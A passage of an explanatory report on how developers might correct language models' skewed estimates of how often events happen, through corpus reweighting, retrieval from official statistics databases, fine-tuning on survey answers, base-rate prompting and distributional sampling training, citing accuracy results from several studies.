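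Some recent work aims at other targets. *XDoGE* (2025) reweights languages to counter the dominance of the largest ones, but bases the weights on training results, not numbers of speakers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models to match given probability distributions, but the distributions are artificial. The closest may be *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which concerns reward models, the programs that rate answers during post-training and tend to prefer long ones. The researchers measure how the weight of each training example affects the model's behaviour, and choose weights that should reduce that preference. In principle, developers could treat an exaggerated murder rate the same way, though a pretraining corpus is vastly larger than a set of rated answers.

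Removing the sources most affected by popularity could backfire. In an exploratory test, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compared how well 1-billion-parameter models graded the severity of distress in posts about well-being. A model trained without Reddit was less accurate than one trained on the full mixture, and it rated nearly every post "mild". Removing computer code did even more damage, so the result may have little to do with what Reddit users write about distress. The test does show that changing the mixture can alter a model's judgement in ways that the removed text wouldn't suggest.

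RegMix could be adapted to base rates with few changes, because its regression can predict any score. Researchers could collect a few hundred events with known frequencies, measure how far each trial model's estimates are from the truth, and search for the mixture with the smallest error. They would have to keep some events out of the search. Otherwise the regression might give more weight to pages that state the tested figures, and the model would learn only those figures. The trial models would also have to be large enough to give meaningful estimates, so the search would need more compute.

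The search would work better with matched text to choose from. *Social Priors* (2026) used a language model to write four versions of about 13,000 documents, each set in a world with a different kind of AI user, to study how such descriptions affect models' trust and cooperation. Similar sets could describe the same town with different accident rates. New documents could also supply the missing reports of ordinary deaths, so developers wouldn't have to repeat nine pages a hundred times. But these documents would have to follow a real register case by case, because a language model that chose the victims could bring back the lopsided proportions seen in invented patients.

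## Can a model's estimates be corrected after pretraining?

Reweighting a corpus means training a new model. Developers can correct an existing model with less compute by giving it the right figure when a user asks, training it further on measured distributions, or changing the prompt. Ordinary post-training doesn't seem to be enough, since it generally did little to improve models' rankings of disease risk in the Cross-Care study.

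### Looking up the figure

A model that retrieves a statistic doesn't need to have learned it, so skewed mentions in its training text matter less. Google tried this in 2024 with DataGemma, a set of models connected to Data Commons, its collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe two methods. One checks figures as the model writes them:

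1. The researchers train the model, on about 400 examples, to attach a question in plain English to each statistic it writes, such as "What is the unemployment rate in California?"
2. Other software picks out the variable and the place, and turns the question into a database query.
3. The user sees the model's figure next to the one from Data Commons.

The other method retrieves the data before the model answers. A small model turns the user's question into several questions for the database, and a larger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer with the resulting tables in its prompt.

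When the models wrote figures first, only 5% of the smaller model's figures and 17% of the larger model's were right, compared with about 58% of the figures from Data Commons. With tables in the prompt, 99% of the figures in the answers matched the tables, but 6–20% of the conclusions the model drew from them were wrong. Coverage was the main weakness. Only 24–29% of the 101 test questions got an answer that used figures from Data Commons. For the rest, the database often had no relevant data.

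### What later systems achieve

In September 2025, Google released a server that lets any compatible AI agent query Data Commons through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) presents the server as a way to reduce invented figures. Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent*, updated in November 2026, still tells users to double-check the responses.

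A pilot by the U.S. Digital Corps, a federal fellowship programme, measured how much such a connection can help. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, 2026) built MCP servers for two American datasets, one of local health estimates and one of federal spending. A typical question asked what percentage of adults in Miami-Dade County had asthma in 2022. Average accuracy across the two datasets rose from 18% to 95%, reaching 100% for health and 89.5% for spending. However, 7 of the 19 spending questions were about definitions and methods, not figures. Three more questions needed data that the server didn't cover, and on these the model sometimes gave a wrong answer where it had previously given no answer.

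The main difficulty was finding the data. When the researchers pasted the database's response into the prompt, ChatGPT gave the right value almost every time. Naming the dataset or asking for sources barely helped when the prompt didn't include that response. Dates caused many of the errors, because the health data for 2022 came out in the 2024 release, but models looked for it in the 2022 release.

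The International Monetary Fund's StatGPT follows the same principle. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *StatGPT* that the language model writes only the query, and the official database returns the published number. They had asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of seven large economies in the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*. ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation, 17% in separate conversations, and 14% with the publication loaded (Conversable Economist, *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics*, 2026). They made only five attempts with the publication loaded, but the result suggests that a long document is a poor substitute for the right table. Even after correct retrieval, the World Bank warns, a model may round or merge the figures when it restates them.

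Accuracy is lower when a model has to find the answer itself. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), the best agent, GPT-5.5, correctly answered 57% of database questions on the first attempt. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 questions about civic information. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right, while five people with a search engine averaged 93% on a sample of the questions. Newer models may do better on both tests.

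Retrieving data from an official register avoids the virality bias in web text, but a web search can reintroduce it. In the Digital Corps tests, ChatGPT often took spending figures from news articles and other third-party pages.

### Training on survey answers

Surveys cover some of what official registers leave out, such as people's opinions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions from American opinion surveys and how different groups answered them. They used 3,229 of the questions for training. The prompt names a group, such as people who live in the South, and asks a multiple-choice question. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities for the answers A, B, C and so on match the share of the group that chose each one.

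The researchers measured the remaining error by Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability would have to move between answers and how far. With answers numbered in order and one step apart, it is

distance = Σ |model's cumulative share up to answer k − people's cumulative share up to answer k|

Suppose half of a group answers "very likely" and half "somewhat likely". If a model puts all its probability on "very likely", half of that probability has to move one step to match the group, a distance of 0.5. If the model splits its probability evenly between "very likely" and "very unlikely", half has to move two steps, from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely", a distance of 1. Checking only the most popular answer would miss this difference.

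The table gives average distances for Llama 3 70B, the largest of the four models, with two reference points. The training data included none of these questions.

| | New topics, same survey programme | Another institution's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

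Training cut this model's distance from the public by 32% on new topics and 40% on the other survey. Suh and colleagues report reductions of up to 46% across the four models, though the averages they list imply a maximum of about 42%. The trained models remained about three times as far from the public as a fresh sample of the same respondents would be.

The gain carried over to new groups. The training data described 22 groups but no age bands, yet training Llama 2 7B closed 45% of the gap between prompting and the resampled respondents for age bands, nearly the same as the 47% for groups it had trained on. The model also became more responsive to the prompt. When the stated level of education changed, its predictions followed the real differences between groups, which they had not done before training.

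More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the improvement. The researchers extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

These results concern opinions. A model could be trained the same way on measurements of how often people do things, but people may misreport how often they lie or lose their temper, and a model trained on their answers would learn those errors.

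Training of this kind can also have side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on similar survey questions. Its average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on new questions, and training on one topic nearly always helped with others. But the model got worse at multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.

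### Asking for the base rate first

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort. Human forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and adjust its base rate to fit the current case. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether the same method helps models. They gave four models 100 questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, and compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability.

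They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so they had plenty of room to improve.

| Instruction | Change in score, main analysis | Change in score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
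| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The two requests for frequencies improved the forecasts slightly, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which ignores that the same questions and models recur throughout the data. Bayesian reasoning, which updates a starting probability with each new piece of evidence, made the forecasts worse in both analyses. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, none of 18 longer prompts gave a robust improvement. One of these prompts, which combined the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning, changed the score by 0.000 in the main analysis.

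A prompt like this can only draw on the model's own frequency estimates. If heavy coverage has led a model to overestimate how often planes crash, asking it to start from the base rate of crashes will give that error more weight. Putting the true figure in the prompt avoids this, but the model may still misuse it. Supplying real survey figures made two of four models better at predicting how people perceive support for climate action, and the other two worse.

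A narrower fix is to define frequency words numerically. Chatbots use "rare" very differently from the official European scale, so a prompt could state that it means at most 1 case in 1,000. There seems to be no published test of how much this helps. A definition would correct the translation between words and numbers, but a model that overestimates a risk tenfold would still choose the wrong word.

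### Stating a distribution and producing it

All these repairs target answers to explicit questions about frequency. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o described distributions better than it sampled from them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) notes the same gap, and other studies have measured both abilities in one model.

In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024), GPT-3.5 consistently gave the share of women in the American population in 2020 as 51% and the share of Black people as about 12%. But when researchers repeatedly asked it to pick a random respondent from that population, the share of Black respondents didn't match the census. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared how accurately models describe human responses and how accurately they simulate them, using nine tasks. Most general-purpose models were better at description, while models trained on human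 behaviour tended to be better at simulation. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulation and last at description. Correcting how a model describes people may therefore not correct how it simulates them, or vice versa.

Training can narrow the gap. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, it gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. They had the model answer each prompt 64 times and rewarded every answer separately:

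reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other 63 answers)

If heads should make up 10% of the answers but makes up 60% of the other answers, an answer of "heads" gets a reward of 2 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −1. "Tails" gets 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = +1, so the model learns to produce it more often. After training, the model's probability of heads for the coin in the first example fell to 0.041.

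The researchers also trained the model on coloured balls in urns and on opinion surveys from many countries. They measured excess error, which is the distance from the target beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. Training removed 80–92% of this error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61–72% on a task about book preferences that the model had not trained on. When the prompts did not state the probabilities and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, the reduction was still 56–69%. The model's general knowledge scores fell by 2.1 points.

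This makes a model's samples follow the target distribution, but it doesn't make a skewed estimate accurate. If a model estimates that 20% of deaths are murders, perfect sampling will produce 200 murders in a thousand death certificates. Developers would have to correct the estimate as well. The method also needs a fixed list of possible outcomes, and Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work.

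### Stories, advice and risks nobody asked about

Free-form text may never trigger a correction. DataGemma's first method attaches a query to each statistic the model writes, but a story about a murdered neighbour contains no statistic to check. Likewise, a user who asks for advice on moving to Chicago hasn't asked how common shootings are, so the model may warn about them without looking up the rate.

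Jo's experiment is the most direct test of whether survey training affects ordinary conversation. The original model and the survey-trained one each answered eight open questions a hundred times, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo found no discernible difference between their answers, and suggests this is because the training had changed only which answer letters the model chose. Jo read the output informally and the model was very small, but the result fits the idea that a correction can apply only in the format in which the model learned it.

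Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show based on short answers from 100 people to questions such as what people read besides books. This time the training did affect free-form text, but for the worse. The model cut off about a third of its stories and told jokes without the punchline.

When models invent people, they also choose traits that the prompt doesn't specify. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models sets of answers to a personality test and asked them to invent the person behind each set. None of the invented populations included a Muslim or a Jew, and 29% of GPT-4o's people were non-binary. Virality bias may not be the cause, but correcting a model's answers to census questions wouldn't necessarily change these populations.

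No published study seems to have corrected a model's estimates of danger and then checked which dangers it mentions unprompted. Researchers could ask a model for the number of deaths from various causes, and in a separate prompt for safety advice to a family moving house, before and after each correction. Because good advice also depends on how easily a danger can be avoided, the test would need pairs of dangers that are equally deadly and equally avoidable but get very different amounts of coverage. If the model's estimates for a pair became equal but its advice still favoured the more newsworthy danger, the correction would have changed only the model's answers to questions about frequency.

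Developers can avoid part of the problem when they simulate people. To simulate patients, for example, ordinary software can draw each patient's age, sex and disease from official tables, and the language model can then write the case around them. The proportions will be right for everything in the tables, but the model will still supply the other details, such as whether the patient's family quarrels at the bedside.
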